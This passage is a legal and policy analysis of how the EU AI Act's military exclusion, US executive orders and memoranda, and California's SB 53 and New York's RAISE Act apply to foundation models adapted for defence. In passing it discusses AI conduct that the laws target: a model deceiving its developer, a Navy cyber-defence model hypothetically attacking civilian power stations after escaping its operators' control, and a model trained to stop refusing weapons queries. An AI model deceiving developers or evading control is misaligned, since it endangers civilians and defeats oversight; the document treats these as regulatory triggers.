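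The Council's 2022 text addresses several of these points. The company in ECNL's example is outside the Act because the exclusion applies whatever the type of entity. A system like Pegasus comes under the Act once a police force uses it to investigate ordinary crime. The governments justified the exclusion with the reasons now in Recital 24, including that national rules already govern national-security work. Their answer on Pegasus is the least convincing, since it works only if somebody outside the security services finds out about the police use.

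A week before the final trilogue, campaigners again urged governments to regulate AI use by police, migration and national security authorities. The European Network Against Racism published their letter, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023). According to EDRi's *Civil society statement* (2023), 16 organisations were behind it.

Their fears are still hard to test. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reports that Hungary made it a crime to take part in Pride events and then used facial recognition against protesters, but had not invoked the national-security exemption at that point. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the AI Act does not make a practice lawful, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije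 Universiteit Brussel replied that this protection usually comes only after the violation.

ECNL's paper discusses spyware and biometric identification but not general-purpose AI. Even the clause's most persistent critics were therefore thinking about finished products.

### The model rules arrived separately

The Slovenian draft that added national security to the exclusion also contained the first article on general-purpose AI. It treated such systems as having no "intended purpose", so selling one would not trigger the Act's requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the draft's examples, which include speech recognition, translation and question answering. Because the draft placed no duties on general-purpose AI, there was no need to ask how the military exclusion applied to it.

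The Council's position of December 2022 created duties for general-purpose AI systems. Because it defined these as a type of AI system, the military exclusion covered them automatically.

This changed when negotiators began to regulate models as well as systems. Parliament's position of June 2023 set requirements for foundation models that applied before anyone built them into a product. In July the Council of the European Union (2023) marked some provisions for later adjustment, depending on how the institutions resolved larger issues such as foundation models. In a paper of 17 October, Spain proposed using training computation to identify "very capable" models. Draft articles in the Council's paper of 28 November set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the final Act lowered to 10^25.

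These dates are consistent with the hypothesis that the drafters wrote the exclusion for products and never rewrote it for models. The clauses around the exclusion support this hypothesis more strongly. In the 2022 text, the scientific research and military exclusions covered only "AI systems". Negotiators later added models to the research exclusions but not to the military one. The Czech Presidency had aligned Article 2(3) with Article 1 when it added "use", but nobody did the same when Article 1 gained a reference to general-purpose models. In late November 2023, Spain asked governments whether they could accept exemptions for open-source models and for open-source systems, listing the two separately, but did not ask about military models.

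No Council note from these stages explains how the rules on defence and general-purpose models should interact. Spain's October paper covers foundation models and national security in consecutive sections of one annex, but neither section mentions the other subject. In November Spain covered them in separate notes, four days apart. The closest connection is in the draft definition of systemic risk, which included "risks to national security", but this phrase concerns threats from models rather than governments' use of models for national security. The definition in the final Act refers to public security instead.

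This absence is only moderate evidence of an oversight, because much of what negotiators say in trilogues is never published. They may also have noticed the problem and left it alone to avoid reopening the dispute with Parliament. France was well placed to notice it. While defending the wide exclusion, it also joined Germany and Italy in opposing Spain's approach to foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Yet Maggiore and colleagues report no French request to extend the exclusion to models.

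The hypothesis is probably right, although the drafters did consider civilian technology adapted for armies. The phrase "with or without modification" covers a contractor that converts a commercial product. But the drafters made no provision for the separate duties that the Act would later attach to the model inside that product.

### Whether the treaties required the clause

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each Member State. It also requires the EU to respect each State's essential functions, including protecting its territory, maintaining law and order and safeguarding national security. Because the treaties rank above regulations, this limit would bind the Commission even if the AI Act had no military exclusion. Spain gave governments a more modest reason for the clause, saying that doubts might persist about what the national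 security exception covered.

The treaties did not require the clause to be as long or as broad as it is. Spain's proposal to restate the treaty in one sentence would have complied with Article 4(2) equally well. The treaties also do not require every EU law to exclude defence completely. The EU's chemicals regulation, for example, lets each member state grant exemptions for defence in specific cases.

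The Court of Justice considered the limits of the national-security exemption from EU law in two judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law under which ministers could order telecoms companies to give intelligence agencies bulk data about people's communications and locations. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to retain such data. Governments argued that the EU's privacy rules did not apply, because the laws protected national security.

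The Court rejected that argument. EU law applied to the duties that the laws imposed on companies, because the EU already regulated how those companies handled data. In a passage that ECNL quotes, the Court held that the aim of protecting national security, by itself, "cannot render EU law inapplicable". But the privacy directive would not apply if an intelligence agency intercepted communications itself, without imposing duties on companies.

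The rulings still left governments considerable freedom. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court allowed them to order general retention of data for a limited period when they faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body had to be able to review the order.

Article 2(3) goes further by exempting private suppliers as well as the security services. The legal researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that this disregards the Court's distinction between purely governmental activity and activity that involves private companies. Vogiatzoglou traces the wording to an almost identical exclusion that governments added to their 2021 position on a new ePrivacy regulation in response to the Court. Because the phrase about the type of entity was first written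 for a rule about telecoms data, its drafters are even less likely to have had foundation models in mind.

The contrary view is that the Court was interpreting a particular directive, which regulates telecoms companies, and did not hold that every new EU law must cover companies that work for security services. In *La Quadrature du Net* it contrasted that directive with the EU's 1995 data protection law, which had excluded State security in general terms, whoever processed the data. In 2006 the Court had applied that exclusion to passenger data that airlines sent to the American authorities. In practice, rules for suppliers could also restrict the security agencies themselves because, as Vogiatzoglou accepts, the agencies may lack the money and skills to build AI systems without industry.

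The contrary view is stronger on whether the clause is lawful, but it does not show that the treaties required the clause. The comparison with telecoms companies is also imperfect, because a defence contractor chooses to work for the State, whereas the telecoms companies were ordered to keep or hand over customer data. A court could limit the clause by reading "national security" narrowly. Vogiatzoglou notes that the Court has long interpreted security exceptions strictly, and that EU data protection law can still apply to a system that the AI Act excludes.

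### What the drafters intended

The Digital Omnibus of 2026 gave legislators an opportunity to revisit the military exclusion in Article 2(3), but they left it unchanged. Governments had other priorities. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains 21 governments' responses to a draft. Their general comments were mainly about deadlines and a proposed ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented. Finland opposed adding anything that might delay the amendments. In April, the Council of the European Union (2026) listed five topics on which the Presidency wanted room to negotiate, and the military exclusion was not among them. One of the five did concern the boundary between models and systems: who should supervise an AI system when the same company also developed the general-purpose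 model behind it.

The drafters clearly meant to exclude defence, since every version of the clause, including Parliament's, mentions military purposes. Member state governments also demanded an exclusion for national security, which Parliament resisted until the final negotiations.

The drafters probably did not foresee how the clause would affect foundation models. This matters for the dispute over whether "AI systems" in Article 2(3) includes models. A court that wanted to extend the exclusion to models could cite the drafters' general aim of keeping defence out of the Act and the 2022 text, which covered general-purpose AI, but it would find no recorded decision to exempt military models from the duties that begin at 10^25 operations.

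The legislators' decision to leave the clause unchanged in 2026 is weak evidence that they approved of it. ECNL and EDRi had criticised the exclusion for years, mainly because of surveillance. There is no sign that anyone asked the legislators whether a company that sells a model only to an army must notify the Commission about it.

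## The US reporting rule of 2023 and the separate track for national security

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It made no exception for models built for the armed forces. The order also provided for rules on federal agencies' own use of AI, but those rules excluded national security systems, a legal category of government information systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons. Biden had officials write separate rules for these systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and rescinded the separate rules in June 2026.

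### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of the order told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intention to do so. The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. This differs from the usual meaning of "dual-use", which is having both civilian and military uses. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

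A company had to report its current and planned training, how it protected that work against attack, who held the model's weights, and the results of any red-team (adversarial) tests. The order did not itself require a company to run such tests. Separately, anyone who owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and capacity.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President ensure American industry can supply the country's defence. The Act includes a power to demand information from companies. Commerce first used that power under the order on 26 January 2024, when it issued a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to.

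The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024) that September. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The bureau would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order and on anything else that affected national security or the model's safety. The company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time.

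### No exemption for military models

Neither section 4.2 nor the proposed rule exempted models built for military use or for military customers. The bureau justified the rule on defence grounds. It said that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers were already using AI and would need foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore had to know which models American companies were building, whether they were reliable enough for work where accidents could be fatal, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. A defence exemption would have excluded some of the models most relevant to this purpose.

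The bureau relied on confidentiality to protect secrets. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish what companies report unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The draft regulation had no procedure for classified projects, and ordinary email would probably not have been secure enough for a company to notify the bureau of one. But the bureau kept the power to decide how companies filed their detailed answers, so it could have arranged a secure channel for those answers.

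Khlaaf and colleagues' argument that the order "effectively" exempted military models therefore concerns only the height of the threshold. The bureau wrote in the Federal Register that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Civilian models below it were also free of the reporting duty, so the order left military models below it uncovered without giving them a specific exemption.

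The order left one narrow gap in reporting. It directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of Commerce, to write guidance on red-team testing, except for AI used in national security systems. Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of tests based on that guidance. Once the guidance existed, a company could have argued that it had no such results to report for a model built into a weapon. The proposed rule would have removed this argument, because its list of topics included "relevant" red-team testing without mentioning the NIST guidance.

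### National security systems and the separate memorandum

Federal information-security law defined national security systems before foundation models existed. The category covers systems that an agency, or a contractor acting for one, uses for intelligence, for cryptology related to national security, for commanding military forces or as part of a weapon. It also covers other systems that are critical to military or intelligence missions, though routine administrative programs such as payroll and logistics do not qualify on that ground. Finally, it includes any system that agencies must protect at all times as classified, whatever its function.

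The US exclusion for national security systems is based on purpose, like the EU's, but is narrower. A program that schedules repairs for army lorries serves a defence purpose under the EU Act. In the United States, unless it was classified, it would probably count as routine logistics and remain under the general rules for federal agencies.

The White House order assigned those general rules to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. The rules had to include minimum safeguards for uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, and each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer. Section 10.1(i) exempted national security systems from these rules and assigned them to a future National Security Memorandum. Section 4.8 gave officials 270 days to draft the memorandum, which had to include safeguards for national-security uses that might affect the rights or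 safety of Americans and, in appropriate contexts, of foreigners.

Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. It set out the general policy. The White House's companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), contained most of the detailed rules.

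The framework had no compute threshold. It imposed duties on government agencies based on how they used AI in national security systems. It prohibited nine uses. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from actions critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. Some prohibitions were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained staff overseeing the estimates.

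Other uses were "high-impact", and an agency could go ahead with them if it followed a list of minimum practices. These uses included identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty. Before using a system, the agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators, and it had to keep monitoring the system afterwards. Autonomous weapons stayed under the Pentagon's own directive.

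An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive any of the minimum practices, but not the prohibitions, for up to a year and could renew the waiver. The officer could not delegate this decision and had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security.

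The memorandum and the framework created several lines of reporting, most of which ended with the President's national security adviser.

| Who reported | What they reported | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI Officer of each agency | Every waiver granted or revoked, with reasons | Agency leadership at once; the department head and the national security adviser within three days |
| Each agency | A yearly inventory of high-impact uses, with their risks | The national security adviser |
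| Privacy and civil liberties officers, or other oversight officials | Their oversight of AI, at least once a year | The head of the agency, and the public as far as secrecy allowed |
| Defense Secretary, Director of National Intelligence and other department heads | The number of waivers, once a year | The public |
| AI Safety Institute | Findings from tests of frontier models, at least once a year | The President, through the national security adviser |

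### Who tested the models

The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, became the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for safety testing. Under the memorandum, it had to seek tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their public release. The tests would examine, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. According to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), two American AI companies had already agreed in August 2024 to let the institute examine major new models before and after release.

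The institute led only the unclassified tests. Biden assigned classified tests of cyber threats to the National Security Agency. He assigned tests of nuclear and radiological risks to the Department of Energy, which could use classified information in them. Where appropriate, the Energy Department also had to test models that testers had fine-tuned to be more capable. The drafters therefore understood that a little further training can change what a model can do. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information.

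Besides misuse by other people, the institute's tests covered harmful behaviour that a model might carry out on its own and, where appropriate, risks such as bias and loss of privacy. But the memorandum made each agency, rather than the institute, responsible for evaluating the systems it was considering for national-security use. The framework asked that, as far as practicable, the evaluator have no direct part in developing the system, but the evaluator could work for the same agency. A defence version of a commercial model could therefore have reached soldiers without being tested by anyone outside the department that planned to use it.

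### The three models under both sets of rules

The contractor in the first running example fine-tunes another company's model with 3×10^22 operations. The order left unclear whether the contractor had to report, because the temporary threshold covered "any model that was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, whoever had trained it. The contractor's version was trained with 3.0003×10^26 operations in total, so the contractor might have had to report if the department considered it to be developing the model. The proposed rule was clearer. It covered a person who conducted a training run above 10^26 operations, and the contractor's run was far smaller. A civilian company would have been in the same position. However, if the contractor owned a cluster big enough to do the work in five minutes, it might have had to report the cluster.

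The separate track was better suited to this case. A military agency that put the contractor's product to a high-impact use had to assess and test it, no matter how little computation the contractor had added. If the agency could not see the training data, it had to get a description of the data from the supplier. The memorandum also directed the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence to develop procedures for sharing information when a contractor's AI system showed safety risks.

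In the second example, the developer of the base model would have had to notify Commerce of its original training run of 3×10^26 operations. The bureau's questions would then have covered any other dual-use foundation model the company was training or planning at the time, including a defence version. The outcome is less clear if the developer had made the defence version a year later. The extra 3×10^24 operations would not have triggered a new notification. The bureau's explanation of the rule said it expected companies to report changes to their earlier information for several more quarters, but the draft regulation only required them to confirm that they had no new activity above the thresholds. A developer could have complied with that text without mentioning the defence version. The draft treated defence no differently from civilian uses here, since a developer could also have left out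 a version for hospitals.

A company that built the defence-only model for the Defense Department would have had to report its plans, its protection of the weights and its test results to Commerce, because training the model takes 1.2×10^26 operations. Under the EU Act, the same company could argue that Article 2(3) removed its duties. If the Defense Department had trained the model with its own staff, Commerce would probably have received no report, because section 4.2 applied to companies developing models. The proposed rule defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres but did not mention federal agencies. A civilian agency that trained its own model would have been equally free of the duty. Once the Defense Department used the model in a national security system, the framework's prohibitions would have applied, along with its minimum practices for any high-impact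 use.

### Planned, but open to objection

The exclusion of national security systems is the clearest case of drafters planning separate civilian and military rules. They named the category, specified which guidance would not apply to it and ordered a replacement by a deadline. A year later, the White House framework stated that every use of AI by a federal agency came under either the OMB guidance or the framework itself. The EU's drafters left no comparable plan. Recital 24 of the AI Act refers to public international law but does not commit anyone to writing new rules.

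The American drafters also had foundation models in mind. Biden's memorandum predicted that agencies might replace many specialised tools with systems built on a shared, general-purpose AI capability. Section 4.2 already covered companies that worked for the military, so the drafters did not need to create a second reporting duty for them.

The main objection to the second set of rules is that they let agencies supervise themselves, largely in secret, and waive safeguards that became inconvenient. The memorandum had a classified annex. The inventories of high-impact uses went to the national security adviser, and the public would learn how many waivers an agency had granted but not necessarily what they were for. The safety tests of commercial models were voluntary. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, welcomed the memorandum as progress in its *FLI Statement on White House National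 Security Memorandum* (2024) but called for compulsory requirements to replace voluntary commitments.

Defenders could reply that the rules were public and that each waiver left a written record with a named official responsible for it. The news site Breaking Defense (2024) reported that only an agency's Chief AI Officer could grant a waiver and that each one had to be reviewed at least once a year. Civil liberties officers also had to include every waiver, with its justification, in the reports they make to Congress and their agency under a 2007 law. Secrecy also applied outside the military track. Companies' reports to Commerce were confidential, so the public would not have learned more about a defence model from them.

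The reply is stronger on secrecy than on independence. The national security adviser works for the President, and the framework gave nobody outside the executive branch power to refuse a waiver. An agency in a hurry might also find it easy to argue that a test was an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. These weaknesses would matter most for a defence version that only the agency using it had tested.

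### What ended in 2025 and 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through another order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. This ended the reporting duty under section 4.2. Commerce had not finalized its proposed rule, which lost the presidential instruction behind it. The Defense Production Act did not change, so the government kept its general power to survey industry, but Commerce no longer had to use that power for foundation models.

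The revocation did not cancel the memorandum, because Biden had issued it separately. The memorandum remained formally in force for another sixteen months, so the national-security rules for agencies lasted longer than the reporting rules for companies. On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The phrase does not name the framework but almost certainly includes it, because the framework was meant to carry out part of the old memorandum.

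NSPM-11 keeps a separate track for national security systems. It ordered a new classified annex and gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to issue a new policy on AI use in those systems. The policy should match the civilian rules as far as appropriate. The memorandum itself has no list of high-impact uses and no detailed prohibitions like the nine in the old framework, but it forbids national-security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

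Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The administration has kept the separate track for agencies but has not restored the compulsory reports from companies. Its June 2026 executive order on advanced models relies on voluntary cooperation instead.

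## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: the clause on lawful federal activity

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties on companies that train foundation models with more than 10^26 operations. Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk. Neither law exempts military models by name, but both exclude risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. A company that supplies the US armed forces is therefore still subject to both laws, but it need not assess or report certain harms that the armed forces might cause. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

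### Duty by duty

Under the enacted text, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the clause narrows only the duties that SB 53 defines in terms of catastrophic risk. The other duties apply in full to a model that soldiers use. In the table, a large developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

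| Duty in SB 53 | Who owes it | Effect of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | The framework remains compulsory but can ignore the excluded risks |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report | Large developers | Excluded risks drop out |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Excluded risks drop out, though a company's internal use is seldom federal activity |
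| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | The ban does not reach statements about excluded risks |
| Report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | All frontier developers | No report if the risk was an excluded one |
| Report a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | No report if only excluded risks increased |
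| Publish a basic transparency report | All frontier developers | None |
| Report death or injury from loss of control of a model | All frontier developers | None |
| Report death or injury resulting from stolen or altered weights, or unauthorised access to them | All frontier developers | None |

Of the duties that survive in full, incident reporting is much more useful than the basic transparency report. The transparency report gives only the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them, so it would show that a defence version existed but not how dangerous it was. A single injury is enough to trigger an incident report. If a defence version escaped its operators' control and injured one soldier, the developer would have to report this to the state's Office of Emergency Services,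 even if the soldier was taking part in a lawful federal operation.

The clause appears again in SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers. That chapter protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who feared the results of a lawful military operation could not rely on the protection for reporting catastrophic risks. The chapter also covers more models than the rest of the law, because it applies to a frontier developer's foundation models of any size. An employee could therefore report concerns about a defence model trained with less than 10^26 operations, even though the company owes no transparency report for it.

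### Which military uses the clause affects

Most military use would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk even without the clause. The definition requires a single, very large incident in which the model does one of a few listed things. One of these is acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a human did it. The definition therefore leaves out a strike if an officer reviews the model's suggested targets before ordering it, because there is human oversight, or if nobody reviews them but the strike is lawful, because the killing is not murder.

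The clause matters more for nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. SB 53 lists expert-level help in creating a nuclear weapon, whoever receives the help. Without the clause, a government laboratory's ordinary use of a model to design warheads would therefore create a catastrophic risk under the law. SB 53 also lists cyberattacks that a model carries out without human oversight, whether or not they are crimes. Developers could hardly be expected to reduce the risk that the United States uses a model to lawfully maintain its nuclear arsenal, and the clause means they do not have to explain how they would.

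The clause covers every federal agency, including immigration and health authorities, not just those responsible for defence. But it does not cover some armed forces that the EU's exclusion would, such as Britain's. A developer that made one version of its model for the US Air Force and another for Britain's Royal Air Force could ignore the risk from a lawful American cyberattack but would have to assess the risk from a British one.

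The clause's effect is less clear when a lawful operation goes wrong. Suppose the Navy uses a model to defend its networks, and the model starts attacking civilian power stations on its own. One could attribute the risk to the model evading its user's control, which SB 53 lists separately as a source of catastrophic risk, or to lawful federal activity, because the Navy was entitled to run the operation. The first reading is more convincing, because the Legislature also required reports of injuries from loss of control, with no exception for federal users.

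### Whose activity, and who decides that it is lawful

SB 53 does not define "activity of the federal government". On a broad reading, the phrase covers everything a company does under a federal contract, including training a defence version of a model on its own computers. Supporters of this reading could cite *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which the Supreme Court held that a contractor was not liable to a landowner for erosion caused by river works that the government had validly authorised. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only what federal agencies do themselves, such as an Air Force unit's use of the finished model.

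The narrow reading fits the text better. The clause refers to activity "of" the government and does not mention work on its behalf. Elsewhere, SB 53 treats a federal entity and the developer that contracts with it as separate parties. The Legislature also instructed courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which is a reason not to read an exception broadly. *Yearsley* was about who pays for damage, whereas SB 53 is mainly about what companies must disclose. If the narrow reading is right, a developer must still assess the risk of losing control of a defence version on its own servers during training, even if the Pentagon is paying for the work.

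The developer first judges whether a federal activity is lawful when it assesses the model's risks. Nobody else is responsible for deciding this in advance. Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation, so a court would probably consider the question only if the Attorney General challenged what a developer had left out of its assessment. The judge might then have to rule on whether a classified operation was lawful. The clause does not specify whether the operation must comply with international law as well as American law.

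Because the clause excludes only lawful activity, a careful developer would also have to assess the risk that an agency will use its model illegally. Most developers will probably assume that the government obeys the law, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the permitted uses of the company's models shows that a developer may want firmer assurances.

### Federal contracts and redactions

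Section 5(d) of SB 53 could matter more to defence suppliers. Under it, the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. This exception can remove any duty in the act, including those that do not depend on catastrophic risk. For example, if a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to reveal that a model existed, the developer could not also publish the model's release date and intended uses, as SB 53 requires.

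The word "strictly" limits the provision. A contract that does not mention disclosure creates no conflict, and a ban on publication need not prevent a confidential report to the state. But because the parties write the contract themselves, an agency and a developer that both wanted secrecy could create a conflict by agreeing to a term that forbids the disclosures the law requires.

This provision in SB 53 comes from SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon, and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harms. The bill's definition of critical harm had no exclusion for federal activity, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). In almost the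 same words as SB 53, the bill exempted developers from duties that conflicted with a federal contract. But it added that those duties still applied to any use outside the contract, even if a federal agency had already developed, trained or used the model. A company that sold a Pentagon model to banks could not have claimed the exemption for those sales. The words "to the extent" in SB 53 probably lead to the same result, but they leave a developer more room to argue that it is exempt.

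Developers can also protect military secrets by redacting the documents they publish. They decide what to remove to protect national security, without asking the state first, and they have to describe and justify each redaction only as far as the security concern allows. The provision seems to assume that some document will still be published, and even a heavily redacted report could reveal that a secret model exists. A developer that could not accept that risk would have to rely on its federal contract or on federal secrecy law, which overrides state law.

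The redaction rule covers only published documents, not incident reports, which go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. These reports need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement of what happened and whether it involved internal use. Before passing a report to the Legislature or another agency, officials must "strongly consider" any risk to national security, but SB 53 does not set up a channel for classified information.

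The Office of Emergency Services could avoid this problem by accepting federal reports instead. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to detect or reduce catastrophic risk and has incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's. Developers could then choose to follow the federal standard, which need not require them to report to California. If the Pentagon adopted a suitable standard, reports on incidents involving defence models could stay within the federal government. New York has a similar arrangement, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that developers must send the state copies of their federal reports.

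### The three models

The contractor in the first running example falls outside SB 53 regardless of the federal-activity clause, because it does not meet the definition of a frontier developer. The act covers a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and the contractor's own 3×10^22 operations are far below it.

The amendments to SB 53 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered in July 2025 added the computing power used for the original training to that used for any later fine-tuning, without specifying who had done each part. A contractor with enough revenue that had only fine-tuned a model might therefore have counted as having trained all of it. The enacted text removes most of that doubt by referring to the computing power that the person has used.

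New York uses nearly the same definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers. Cooley is more cautious and advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them. The contractor would face little risk of being covered, but a company that had trained its own frontier model might have to report on a modified version of another developer's model. Such a company is already a frontier developer, and SB 53 requires a report on a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model" without specifying that the company must have trained the original.

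SB 1047 would not have covered the contractor either. Under that bill, fine-tuning would have made someone a developer only if it took at least 3×10^25 operations, a thousand times what the contractor uses, and cost more than $10 million. But the bill would have required the original developer to explain how its tests addressed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. SB 53 has no such requirement, so it doesn't require anyone to consider how military fine-tuning might change the model.

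In the second example, the original developer trains its model for a further 3×10^24 operations to make a defence version. The developer is a frontier developer because of the base model, and if it is also a large frontier developer, its safety framework must cover the defence version. It would have to assess the danger that a private customer's autonomous cyberattack causes $1 billion in damage, but the federal-activity clause lets it leave out the same danger from a lawful attack by US Cyber Command.

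The developer must publish a transparency report only if the defence version is "substantially modified". Under SB 53, large developers set the criteria for this in their own frameworks and can face a penalty for not following them. A criterion based on computation would probably exclude a version with 1% more training. One based on capabilities or safeguards might include it, especially if the developer had trained the model to stop refusing requests about weapons. The report would be due even if only one agency received the model, because SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is evaluation.

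A developer might avoid some of these duties by giving the defence work to a subsidiary. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies but not their computing power. A subsidiary that did only the extra training would have used 3×10^24 operations, far below the threshold. SB 1047 instructed courts to look past corporate structures set up purposely and unreasonably to limit liability. SB 53 does not, although courts have general powers to disregard sham arrangements.

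The defence-only model took 1.2×10^26 operations to train, so a company that trained it for the Defense Department would be a frontier developer. Because the model is new, the company would have to publish a basic transparency report on delivery, subject to redactions and the terms of its contract. The federal government would be the only customer, so the clause would remove most of the risks of ordinary use from any assessment. If the company was a large developer, it would still have to consider loss of control and unlawful use. A specialist defence firm with less than $500 million in revenue would need neither a framework nor risk summaries. SB 53's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so the state could not fine such a firm under the act for failing to publish the basic report.

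SB 53 would almost certainly not apply to a model the Defense Department trained with its own staff, because a state cannot regulate a federal department directly. SB 1047 made this exclusion explicit by limiting "person" to nongovernmental bodies, but SB 53 leaves the word undefined.

New York's RAISE Act adds a geographical limit by applying only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a defence model trained in Texas and used on a base in Virginia. Where the Act does apply, large developers must also file a disclosure statement identifying their main owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Neither duty depends on catastrophic risk, so the federal-activity clause does not affect them.

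### How the clause entered SB 53

The clause was a late concession. The draft that the Assembly committee considered on 16 July 2025 did not include it, although that draft already contained the provision on federal contracts and allowed redactions for national security. By the next hearing, on 11 September, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had accepted many changes. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis for that hearing, describes them as narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns". They included the exemption for lawful federal activity, a smaller maximum penalty and the removal of independent audits.

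The analysis does not identify who asked for the exemption, but the request probably came from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups. In a letter in the committee's July analysis, they complained that the definition of catastrophic risk was too broad and asked that it exclude, among other things, "federation operation, publicly available data, nonmaterial contribution". "Federation operation" is probably a slip for "federal operation". The enacted definition's three exclusions match these items: lawful federal activity, publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Other opponents may also have asked for the clause.

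The letter did not explain why federal operations should be exempt. The groups may have had military customers in mind, or may have wanted to avoid responsibility for anything a government customer did. Neither committee analysis discusses defence contracts. Both mention lethal autonomous weapons only in a footnote, which describes them as typically narrow systems developed for that purpose. This suggests the committee's staff thought of military AI as separate from the foundation models they were regulating.

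People also had little time to examine the clause. According to the September analysis, the latest amendments had gone into print only late the previous week, so some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

The drafters knew that other companies adapt frontier models. In July and September, the trade groups asked for a guarantee that the original developer would not be responsible for versions that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. They argued that a developer cannot report incidents in systems it does not control. The Legislature did not add the guarantee. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and it is unclear whether a model is still the developer's after a defence contractor has modified it. The trade groups had alerted legislators to this problem, though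 no one had described it to them in military terms.

### New York copies the wording

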